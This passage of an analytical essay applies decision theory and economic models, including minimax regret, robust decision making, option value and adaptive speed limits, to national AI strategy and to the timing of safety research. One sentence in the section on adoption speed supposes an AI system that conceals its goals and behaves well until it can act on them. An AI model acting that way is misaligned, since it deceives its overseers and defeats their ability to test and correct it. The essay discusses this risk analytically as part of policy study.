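| Hedged diffusion | 20 | 15 | 10 | 15 |

Hedged diffusion performs best by a wide margin. In *Producing Policy Recommendations*, Opocher (2026) interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker could have to pay if they had to compensate people for every wrong decision.

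The two ministers, who put the probability at 15 and 60 per cent, would both choose hedged diffusion by expected value, so they would not need to settle their disagreement. But the table assumes that the hedge works well. If the hedge scored 60 and −20 instead, it would not have the highest expected value at any probability. Minimax regret would still favour it, because its largest regret would be 50, against 60 for slow adoption. The case for hedging therefore depends on how well the hedge works in each future, which invented scores cannot show.

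### An option nobody wants

Suppose someone proposes a fourth policy, a crash programme in which the state puts most of its effort into building and securing frontier AI. It scores −50 in a plateau and 100 in a transformation. It has the highest expected value only if the chance of transformation is above about 63 per cent, and it is not the choice under maximin or minimax regret. However, adding it to the list changes which of the original three policies minimax regret selects.

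The best available score in a transformation is now 100 instead of 30, so every older policy has 70 more points of regret there. The largest regrets become 200 for diffusion-first, 70 for slow adoption, 80 for hedged diffusion and 150 for the crash programme. Slow adoption wins, although its scores and the hedge's have not changed.

In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), the economist Charles Manski discusses this objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954 and Ken Binmore later supported. Chernoff thought that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Defenders of minimax regret reply that a planner has to choose well from the options that exist, and that consistency across hypothetical menus has no value of its own. This reply has some force in AI policy. The United States could run a crash programme and a small country could not, so the United States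 gives up more by hedging, and it may be reasonable to count that missed opportunity.

It is less convincing in this table. Once the crash programme is available, slow adoption does not have the highest expected value at any probability. A government that put three-quarters of its effort into the hedge and a quarter into the crash programme would score about 51 and 40 in the two futures if payoffs were proportional to effort, beating slow adoption in both. The remedy may be to include such mixtures among the options. A mix of about 70 per cent hedge and 30 per cent crash programme has a largest regret of 56, lower than that of any single policy.

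Some policies cannot be mixed like this. For example, a government would learn little from releasing a quarter of an open-weight model. A lobbyist could also change which policy minimax regret selects by getting an extreme proposal onto the list of options. A ministry that uses minimax regret should therefore settle which options are feasible before calculating regrets.

### Which futures belong in the table

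Dominitz and Manski ask whether AI will outperform people at decisions where some of the data are missing, and they use decision theory to define good performance. Despite their paper's title, they do not apply expected value, maximin or minimax regret to national strategy, nor do they regard any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. They think intelligence lies mainly in choosing a realistic list of possible futures. Someone who lists too few has "incredible certitude", a strong belief without a credible basis, while someone who lists far too many discards credible information.

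In one of their examples, an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people sampled had responded. Without any assumption about the rest, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters arrive at a single figure by assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents. A weaker assumption, that support among non-respondents was within five points of support among respondents, gives a range of about 49 to 59 per cent. Collecting more responses at the same response rate does not narrow the range.

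Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning methods will beat people at this, because most published methods make the same convenient assumption as the pollsters. That forecast may not hold in such a fast-moving field, and they acknowledge that they cannot see proprietary research. They also make a more durable logical point, that computation cannot recover missing data without some assumption about the data.

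Governments planning for AI cannot observe how their country would have fared under a policy they did not adopt, or how systems that do not yet exist would behave. The list of possible futures they consider must therefore rest partly on assumptions, and changing that list can change the policy they choose even if they keep the same decision rule.

*AI under great uncertainty* (2021) describes an even harder case, in which decision-makers have not identified all the options or consequences, or cannot say where the problem begins and ends. It places public decisions about using machine learning here, because the definition of AI is vague, the outcomes are uncertain and regulation lags behind the technology. The table is then missing rows and columns that none of the three rules can supply.

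### Testing a plan until it breaks

Robust decision making tests candidate policies against many simulated futures, finds where each fails and revises it. It grew out of an argument at RAND, the American research organisation, about computer models of combat. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British fleet took weeks to arrive, and everyone knew what forces each side had. Sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were meant to provide insight, and the sceptics wondered what that insight was worth. RAND researchers later found that they could use models nobody trusted to predict by running them thousands of times under different assumptions to learn which plans fail and why. They published the first examples in the 1990s.

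Planners used the method on a large scale for the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. In 2010 the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states began a study of whether the river could meet demand until 2060.

They first agreed on four things. The policies were combinations of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. The uncertainties were future river flow, demand for water and the rules for operating the reservoirs. The model was the bureau's own month-by-month simulation of the river and 12 reservoirs. The measures of success included keeping Lake Mead, one of the main reservoirs, above 1,000 feet (305 metres), and delivering enough water from the upper states to the lower ones.

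The analysts then ran existing policy through 23,508 futures and searched the results for the conditions that made it fail. For the lower states, it failed when the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and the flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Nobody had to estimate how likely these conditions were, so parties who disagreed about climate change could still agree that the policy would fail under them.

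They then revised the plan by designing four portfolios of investments, each with its own signposts. Signposts are observable developments, named in advance, that prompt a review of the strategy. In the simulation, a manager checked the levels of two reservoirs and the previous five years of flow, and began the next investment when a reading fell below its threshold. When water supply declined, the two portfolios that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A portfolio focused on the environment cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion but protected the lake less well.

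The states still had to decide how much to spend on reliability, because the method does not answer that question. No portfolio was enough in the driest futures. A follow-up analysis in 2015 found that if severe decline had about a 30 per cent chance, the states would probably need larger changes, such as new pricing and water markets. The parties therefore still had to consider probability, but this was easier because they only had to judge whether the chance was above or below a threshold. Smith, Zagona and colleagues (2022), in *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning*, cite the unexpected severity and length of the river's drought as evidence that such planning faces deep uncertainty.

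### How far anyone has taken this for AI

Nobody appears to have applied robust decision making in full to a national AI strategy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* comes closest, applying the method's principles to emergencies involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. It selects scenarios for variety, regardless of likelihood, and then identifies the government capabilities each would require. British pandemic planning illustrates why variety matters. Influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread.

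In this small pilot, the researchers rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They relied on their own judgement, whereas the Colorado planners used a simulation. They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If this held up in a larger study, a government could start on those capabilities before settling its attitude to risk. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed system met it in 32 per cent. Broadly useful measures may therefore not be sufficient.

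The pilot also has no signposts for when to invest, which the researchers call a real limit. Sarma and colleagues suggest that either of two developments should prompt a reassessment of plans that assume slow progress: AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They reject automatic triggers because AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted difficult benchmarks without any single result changing policy much. But an automatic rule would at least make inaction harder, and their objection also applies to scheduled reviews if ministers can ignore them.

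The main thing missing is a simulation of AI diffusion. RAND researchers once tested carbon taxes and technology subsidies in 1,611 futures, using a model with thirty uncertain inputs, and required each future to reproduce economic history from 1950 to 2000. A model of AI diffusion would have only a few years of relevant history to match. The method was designed for models that predict poorly, so the model would not need to predict well, but both sides of the debate would have to accept that it covered the futures they care about.

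Even without a simulation, a ministry can look for the assumptions its plan depends on. In the original three-policy table, hedged diffusion remains the minimax-regret choice unless its score drops below 40 in a plateau or below −30 in a transformation. In practice, this would mean that safeguards slowed adoption far more than expected or failed against very capable systems. Evidence of either would be a useful warning sign, and an evaluation body could start looking for it now.

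### Is it worse to prepare too little?

A simple formula expresses the argument that under-preparing is worse than over-preparing. Let *p* be the probability of a transformation, *U* the loss from being unprepared for it, and *O* the loss from preparing needlessly. Preparing has the higher expected value when *p* is greater than *O* / (*O* + *U*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two losses are equal, and 10 per cent if being unprepared is nine times as bad.

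The ratio depends on the preparation. Compared with diffusion-first in the table, the hedge loses 15 points if it proves unnecessary and gains 120 if it proves necessary, so the threshold is 11 per cent. The figures for slow adoption are 60 and 130, which give a threshold of 32 per cent, and those for the crash programme are 150 and 200, which give 43 per cent. A minister who says it is better to be over-prepared has not given a reason to prefer any of these options to the others.

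Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) calculated an asymmetry of this kind for climate policy in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*. They built 100 models of the climate and economy, found the best emissions path for each, and tested every path in all 100. The path with the smallest maximum regret reached full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years before the path based on giving every model equal probability. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused, on average, four times the regret of emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret was fifteen times as great.

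Minimising average regret gave nearly the same path until 2050, so the result does not depend entirely on the worst case. But it depends heavily on models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, and economists dispute those models. The equivalent assumption for AI would be that wide diffusion makes a later catastrophe much more likely, and nobody has comparable models of that. If diffusion mainly strengthened defences, slow adoption could leave a country unprepared.

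The asymmetry also affects how much evidence a government should demand before it acts. Standard statistical tests limit the rate of false alarms, usually to 5 per cent, but not the rate of missed dangers. Manski argues against this in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, saying that planners should also consider how large a loss each error causes. He multiplies the chance of an error by that loss to get the regret.

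Suppose a ministry follows diffusion-first and will switch to the hedge if an evaluator warns of transformation. A false alarm leads to a regret of 15 points, and a missed transformation to a regret of 120. If the evaluator gives a false alarm in 20 per cent of plateaus and misses 10 per cent of transformations, the expected regret is 3 in a plateau and 12 in a transformation. If the ministry insists on a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the evaluator then misses 40 per cent of transformations, the expected regrets are 0.75 and 48, so the stricter standard of proof quadruples the larger one. Hedging from the start has a largest regret of 15, which is slightly worse than the looser warning system and much better than the strict one.

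Sarma and colleagues point out, however, that the two errors are not equally visible. If a dangerous system causes harm, people can see that the government failed to prepare, but nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented. A government could therefore overestimate the asymmetry because one side of it is easier to picture. It may also underestimate the asymmetry, since ministers have to find the money now and a catastrophe might not happen until their successors are in office.

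Sarma and colleagues would resolve the dispute by favouring investments that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems. This is sensible for those investments, but it mostly postpones the argument about measures such as strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense only if powerful AI is coming soon. A ban on releasing certain open-weight models helps in some futures and does harm in others, so a government still has to decide how likely each is. Waiting can have value here if the government expects to learn something (economists call this option value), but a one-off table omits that value.

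### Tiny chances of vast losses

The asymmetry argument becomes less reliable as the imagined loss grows. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the scale American regulators use, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. Any policy that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would then be worth $80 billion. Nobody can measure a change that small, and an advocate could claim it for almost any policy.

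Suppose the original table also included a third future, in which AI causes a catastrophe that only slow adoption prevents. Slow adoption scores 30 in this future, and the other two policies score −1,000. Maximin and minimax regret now both lead to slow adoption, however unlikely the catastrophe is. If the odds of a plateau against an ordinary transformation remain 70:30, the hedge has a higher expected value than slow adoption until the probability of catastrophe reaches about 2.7 per cent. But a very unlikely catastrophe can also determine the choice under expected value if the loss is large enough. With a loss of a million points instead of a thousand, the threshold drops to about one in 35,000.

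If no policy can prevent the catastrophe, maximin and minimax regret treat it differently. Suppose diffusion-first and slow adoption score −1,000 in the third future and the hedge scores −999. Maximin then favors the hedge because of that single point, and the other two futures have no influence. The catastrophe barely affects minimax regret, because regret counts only the harm that a different choice would have avoided.

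This distinction matters for proposals to halt AI development. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a treaty under which governments would not permit work that materially advances towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly refusing to sign. A country that wrongly halted would lose the benefits of frontier AI and could fall behind any country that did not comply. Signing looks like an easy choice when these outcomes are compared without probabilities, but the treaty needs several governments to act together. A country that stopped alone might lose the benefits and still face the same catastrophe, so its decision table needs separate columns for what the others do.

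A strict national rule might prevent a disaster, but it might also move development to a less careful country or delay a defence against a pandemic. If a measure's supporters can cite a one-in-a-million chance of benefit, its opponents can cite a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and no evidence would show which is more likely. Opocher reports a related criticism of minimax methods in economics, that their results often rest on worst cases that are implausible in practice. He suggests dropping worst cases that the data have ruled out and recalculating. A government could do this with AI, although the evidence so far rules out very few of the severe cases.

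Transformative AI remains a real possibility. Even Erdil, who expects a long wait, gives a one-in-five chance of a very early intelligence explosion. But the effect of a particular measure may be tiny, or the opposite of what was intended. The objection therefore has little force against an evaluation team whose work would be useful anyway, but a good deal against an expensive restriction justified only by an unexplained reduction in the chance of extinction. Supporters of such a restriction should at least be able to say how it would prevent extinction and what evidence would change their minds.

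Some governments ignore risks below a certain likelihood. Britain's threshold of one in 100,000 a year keeps far-fetched disasters from dominating the budget, but applying it requires an estimate of the likelihood, which is what people disagree about. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, some forecasts now put severe AI risks well above the threshold. The British assessment's two-year horizon is harder to defend than its threshold, because hiring and training people to deal with a danger can take longer than two years.

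## Economic models of adoption speed: learning before an irreversible step

A one-off decision table leaves out option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Option value matters most before an irreversible step.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considered building on land whose value as wilderness was uncertain. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examined plans for a ring road through the public forests around Paris. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they do not mind risk.

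Suppose a government is deciding whether to let AI agents run its payment system and power grid, and could not take the work back afterwards. By the second period, it will learn whether the agents are reliable, which has a 70 per cent chance. In this invented scoring, adoption yields 20 points in the first period. In the second, it yields 100 points if the agents are reliable and loses 100 if they are not. Adopting now is therefore worth 20 + 70 − 30 = 60 points on average. If the government waits, it gives up the first 20 points but adopts only if the agents prove reliable, which is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 points on average. It should therefore wait, even though adopting now has a positive expected value and would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

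The ten-point advantage of waiting is the expected loss it avoids (30) minus the benefit it gives up (20). Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that people confuse the value of information with the value of waiting for it. Here the information is worth 30 points, because a government that waited and learned nothing would adopt anyway and expect only 40. Information of this kind never has negative value, but waiting for it can still be a mistake. If the first-period benefit were 40, for example, the government should adopt immediately.

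Delay also gains nothing if the government won't learn anything by waiting. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* adds that both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. Climate policy spends money that can't be recovered on equipment that may prove unnecessary, while delay may allow permanent warming. The OECD found few estimates of how large option value is in practice. In one, a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. The same could easily be true of AI, where estimates of the possible harm differ enormously.

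### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have harmful uses that will eventually cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back and suffer damage every year from then on. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because people can do more harm with a more capable system.

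Society learns about the danger only by waiting, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's worked example, the chance starts at 20 per cent, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By their formula, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch once this year's gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck. If the two technologies start out equally good, the condition is:

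*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O* / (*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − 1)*N* / (*ρ* − *h*)]

*O* and *N* are the sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, which grow at rates *g* and *h*. *μ* is the current chance that a disaster is coming, *λ* is its yearly rate of arrival, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Yearly damage is *δ* times the new output, and *ρ* is the rate at which society discounts the future. The square brackets contain the total loss to a sector that cannot switch back, which is the old output plus the damage in excess of what the new technology still produces.

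Adoption under this rule starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 per cent and the old technology's growth at 2 per cent. They assume that half of the sectors that switch cannot switch back, and that yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Solving the condition for year 30 gives adoption in about 29 per cent of sectors for the slower-growing technology and 14 per cent for the faster one.

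Counterintuitively, a better technology should spread more slowly, because of the last term of the formula. At a 4 per cent discount rate, damage that grows at 2.6 per cent a year adds up to about 71 times its first-year value, while damage that grows at 3.8 per cent adds up to 500 times. Delay also matters less when growth is fast, since most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When damage is smaller than output, faster growth calls for faster, though still gradual, adoption. In the model, whether fast-improving AI should be adopted faster or slower therefore depends on the size of the damage relative to output, which nobody has measured. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, because otherwise future benefits become infinite. The 3.8 per cent case is close to what economists forecast if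 AI advances rapidly, but a tenfold acceleration of growth is outside the model's range.

Firms would adopt AI faster than the model recommends, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company, for example, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A single tax on AI use would slow adoption everywhere but could not change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a "regulatory sandbox" can improve on doing nothing. It lets sectors where a disaster would do little damage adopt freely and makes the others wait until a set date.

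### Learning from use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. In this two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in time equals that share.

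The table shows the best first-period share for one set of invented numbers. AI yields 1 point per period and, if it is harmful, also does 3 points of damage. Second-period points count nine-tenths as much as first-period points.

| Chance that AI is harmful | No way to learn | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% |
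| 36% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 45% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If the chance of harm is 45 per cent, universal adoption loses 0.35 points on average in the first period. But if no harm appears, the regulator knows that AI is safe and can keep it, which is worth about 0.5 points. A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good should therefore still try it if it can be stopped. If adoption is permanent, learning makes optimists more cautious and gives moderate pessimists a reason to adopt AI in part of the economy.

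The model suits harms that society can survive while it learns. Gans considers lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats them as similar to the harms of earlier information technology. If the first serious harm could be an irrecoverable catastrophe, learning through use is a very poor approach because society might discover the danger too late.

Laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. Gans argues that it works less well when people react to a technology. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions of people use it. AI in schools may discourage some students while giving others better ways to study.

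Fisher and Hanemann addressed the same objection in the 1980s. They agreed that an oil company learns what is under the seabed by drilling, which strengthens the case for some drilling. But they thought this example was unrepresentative, since biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. AI falls between these cases. Evaluators need a model to exist before they can test whether it helps people make a pathogen, but it doesn't need to be widely used. Learning how AI affects employment does require wide use, so the argument for learning from use is stronger for labour policy than for biosecurity.

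### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning. A firm can scale up a technology, by developing or deploying it further, but cannot scale it back down. Each increase in scale and each period of waiting reveals something about the danger. The two can interact. For example, a side effect may appear only after people have used the technology at a certain scale for several years. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes risks too readily, either because others bear much of the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains.

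The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and revises it as evidence arrives. The firm pays no tax or penalty below the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two things about this policy, one of which is a worst-case guarantee. The regulator does not know what the firm knows or exactly how reckless it is, so it can judge each policy by how society would fare under the worst combination of the two. No policy does better than the speed limit by this standard. Whatever the firm knows, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly. This is because the firm is keener than society to scale up, so if it stays below the cap, it has learned something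 discouraging or wants to keep its options open, and society benefits from its caution.

The guarantee means only that no other policy has a better worst case, so the policy may still be unsafe. A regulator with poor information could set the cap far too high. The model also assumes that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and can stop it, which is a demanding assumption when a company's most capable models run only inside the company.

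The other result is that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and best in the worst case. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Many policies fail this test. A firm may change its behaviour now to influence a rule it expects the regulator to rewrite, or the regulator may lose its reason to enforce a rule once the technology has spread. Because the speed limit passes, a regulator can adopt it without binding itself in advance. This is useful for a democracy, although the proof assumes that the regulator's values stay the same, and an election can change them.

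Koh and Sanguanmoo do not calculate what the cap should be. They argue that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was premature, because more powerful systems had caused no significant harm by mid-2026 and people had learned a great deal from scaling. This reasoning is weaker than the rest of the paper. A risky decision can turn out well and still have been a mistake, so the letter has to be judged on what people knew in 2023.

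### Undoing harm and detecting it early

These economists reach different conclusions mainly because they make different factual assumptions about whether society can undo the harm and whether small-scale use reveals the dangers of large-scale use. The earlier example of AI agents running payments and the grid illustrates how much these assumptions matter. The table adds a third choice to that example, trying the agents in a tenth of the services.

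| What is true | Adopt everywhere now | Try a tenth | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the danger; adoption is permanent | 60 | 69 | 70 |
| Even a small trial reveals the danger, but waiting does not; adoption is permanent | 60 | 69 | 40 |
| Only full-scale use reveals the danger; adoption is permanent | 60 | 42 | 40 |
| Time reveals the danger; adoption is reversible | 90 | 72 | 70 |

Each choice is best in at least one row, even though the benefits, losses and probabilities are the same in every row. The trial does well in the first two rows, so it is sensible for a government that does not know which of them applies. In the third row, the government cannot learn in time, so it has no reason to delay. It should adopt now at these odds, but never adopt if the chance of danger is as high as 65 per cent.

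Most real trials would detect some dangers and miss others. In this example, the trial is better than immediate adoption only if it detects the danger at least two-thirds of the time. Under Gans's assumption, a trial in a tenth of services would detect it only a tenth of the time. If that trial found no danger, the chance of danger would fall only from 30 per cent to about 28 per cent, and a minister who concluded that adoption was safe would be seriously mistaken.

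Companies have their own reasons to run trials. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI now, pay a limited cost for a pilot, or wait. Waiting saves money, but the firm learns nothing about how AI fits its own work. Deploying now partly ties the firm to today's systems while better ones arrive. The irreversible step in this model is the firm's spending. The firm does not consider harm to other people, so even a well-run company pilot may not test for the dangers that a government cares about.

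Some technologies have been easier to abandon than others. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that governments moved industry away from ozone-depleting refrigerants and leaded petrol once the damage was clear. Switching from petrol cars to electric ones took far longer, although people had known for decades that petrol cars polluted more. The American navy chose light-water nuclear reactors for its submarines, and private companies then built on that design while alternatives fell behind. Even a successful switch may not undo earlier harm, since banning leaded petrol did not restore the health of people it had already poisoned.

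*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. A ministry can stop using an AI drafting tool within weeks, but it would need years to take back a benefits system if the staff who ran it had left. Open-weight releases and model thefts are among the hardest to reverse.

### Speed in each future

In a tool-AI world, most of the conditions for fast domestic adoption hold. The typical harms are smaller than the benefits, firms and agencies can correct many of them, and some appear only when people use AI in real work. Gans's reversible case and Acemoglu and Lensman's small-damage case both apply, so a government that waited would lose benefits every year and gain little protection. Even in this world, there are exceptions for open-weight release of dangerous capabilities and for any use of AI in critical services that would leave nobody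 able to do the work without it.

The conditions for caution are more likely to hold if AI is transformative. Damage may grow with capability, and some of it may be permanent. Small-scale use could be misleading, because a system that conceals its goals might behave well until it has enough power to act on them. Waiting does not necessarily solve this problem. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster is evidence about the technology at all later levels of quality, but experience with weak AI systems provides much less evidence about systems that can do things the weak ones could not.

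Waiting therefore helps only if researchers and evaluators use the time to study the systems that matter. They may not have much time, because at the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic's models, they would have half as long to study each step in capability. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that slower scaling can also allow time to reduce the danger itself, which raises the question of how much to spend on safety research.

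A government unsure which future it faces can set different speeds for different steps. It could encourage domestic use of models that evaluators have studied for some time, limit how quickly companies scale up the most capable systems, and delay irreversible steps until the evidence is better. In a tool-AI world, this would cost less than slowing adoption everywhere, because most businesses do not need the newest model. It could still be expensive if the limit delayed a model especially good at finding software flaws or designing medicines.

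### The risks of standing still

Acemoglu and Lensman treat the old technology as safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this is a mistake when the danger is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human welfare. The world already has nuclear weapons and can engineer pathogens. If it stopped developing, it would face those dangers every year without improving its defences, and a catastrophe would be certain to happen eventually.

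Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the term "state risk" for a danger that depends on the current level of technology. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.5 per cent until the world develops good defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is about 39 per cent. If technology advances twice as fast and the defences arrive in 50 years, the total is about 22 per cent. Faster growth can raise the danger in the short run and still lower the total, because the world spends less time in each dangerous state. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

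Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing something new. Stopping lowers this risk because it avoids future experiments altogether. Running the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged if each is equally dangerous whenever it happens. A revised version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. It also accepts, in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, that faster growth increases transition risk when risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. AI development may well meet that condition, because companies in a hurry have less time to check each system before they build the next.

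Their strongest results apply when all technologies accelerate together, and they also give a counterexample. If safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology speeds up enough, the chance of long-term survival can fall to zero. AI could produce this pattern if models improve at the speed of computers while legislatures and safety institutions work no faster than before. It could also do the reverse by speeding up work on vaccines, secure software and the control of AI itself. Whether faster AI is safer depends heavily on which of these effects is larger.

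The argument is also much stronger against permanent stagnation than against a delay. Suppose dangers other than AI carry a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, and a five-year delay in AI postpones better defences by the same five years. The delay then adds about half a percentage point of risk, so on these terms it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the objection that hurrying may not be worthwhile if today's risk is low and the coming peak is high. In the basic model, hurrying through the whole sequence still lowers the total risk, but it brings the dangerous peak sooner, which is a drawback for people who care mainly about the next few decades.

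### A rival that does not wait

None of these models includes a second country making its own choice. The researcher Carl Shulman criticised an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, for treating policy as one worldwide decision in which people weigh consumption against danger. States also develop dangerous technologies because they fear each other, and becoming richer does not remove that fear.

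Suppose two identical countries face the choice about AI agents. A country on its own should wait, because adoption is permanent and it becomes clear over time whether the agents are dangerous. But assume also that a country that adopts first gains 15 points at the other's expense, and that if the agents prove dangerous, both countries suffer the full loss even if only one adopted them. The table gives one country's expected score.

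| | Rival waits | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 25 |
| Adopt now | 75 | 60 |

Each country does better by adopting, whatever the other does, so both adopt and score 60, although both would score 70 if they waited. An agreement to wait would gain each country ten points, but a country that secretly broke it would gain another five, so the agreement needs some way to check compliance. A country cannot secure the option value of delay through a national speed limit alone, because that value depends on the other country waiting too.

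The result reverses if the harm stays within the country that adopts and going first brings no advantage. A rival's early adoption then helps the waiting country, which can watch what happens and still score 70, even if it would have learned nothing just by waiting. Each country would therefore prefer the other to go first. This is closer to a tool-AI world, where a country that adopts a year late can buy better systems and copy what worked elsewhere.

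The table with the harsher assumptions is closer to a transformative future, but it treats adoption as a single act. A government could develop or buy the most capable models, protect them and study them without giving them control of its power grid. A race in capability is therefore a stronger reason to have such models than to spread them through the economy. It is a reason for rapid diffusion at home only if wide use itself adds to national power.

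## The value of safety research and state capacity bought early

Waiting has value when a government can act just as well later, but with safety research it often cannot, because researchers take time to train and experiments take time to run. A government that delays may lose the chance to respond well. Early funding is like buying an option, since the government spends money well in advance to be able to act later. The option can also expire, because findings about current models may not apply to their successors and a team scatters once its funding stops.

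### Starting now or waiting for a signal

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a research programme costs 10 points and a country would lose 1,000 in a transformative future. If the programme starts now, it averts 10 per cent of that loss. If the government waits for a clear signal that transformation is coming, the programme has less time and averts only 4 per cent, but the government pays for it only if it is needed.

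If *p* is the probability of transformation, starting now is worth 100*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 40*p* − 10*p*, or 30*p*. Starting now is therefore better when *p* is above one in seven. The two ministers who put the chance at 15 and 60 per cent would both start now, though 15 per cent is barely above the threshold.

The threshold moves a great deal when the assumptions about research change.

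| Assumption | Start now if the chance of transformation is above |
|---|---|
| Original example | 14% (1 in 7) |
| Early findings age, so starting now averts only 5% of the loss | 50% (1 in 2) |
| Research also yields 6 points in a plateau, through more reliable products | 6% |
| Both of these | 29% |
| The signal comes in time in only half of transformations | 12% |

People debating early safety research usually focus on *p*, the probability of transformative AI, but here how well the results age matters at least as much. Someone who puts *p* at 40 per cent should wait if they expect today's findings to age this badly, while a sceptic who puts it at 10 per cent should start now if the research would also make ordinary products more reliable.

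A cheaper option is for the government to pay 2 points for a small standing team that averts nothing by itself but keeps enough expertise together for a full programme to start quickly. After the signal, that programme costs 10 points and averts 7 per cent of the loss instead of 4. This option is worth 60*p* − 2 points and is the best choice when *p* is between about 7 and 20 per cent. At 15 per cent it is worth 7 points, against 5 for starting in full and 4.5 for waiting. A government can therefore have good reason to pay for people and facilities before it is ready to pay for a large research programme.

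### What it would be worth to remove the risk

Invented losses can illustrate the effect of timing, but not how much to spend. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) try to quantify the danger. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and must weigh faster growth against the risk of extinction. Consumption grows at 1.75 per cent a year without transformative AI and, in their main example, at 30 per cent with it. In the simplest case, AI either brings that growth or kills everyone at once. If *W*₀ is total future welfare without transformative AI and *W*₁ is total future welfare with safe transformative AI, the largest risk worth taking is 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

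The result depends heavily on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45 per cent. With 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28 per cent, and with 2 it is about 0.001 per cent. When the coefficient is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, so people already close to it would gain little from further growth but could still lose everything.

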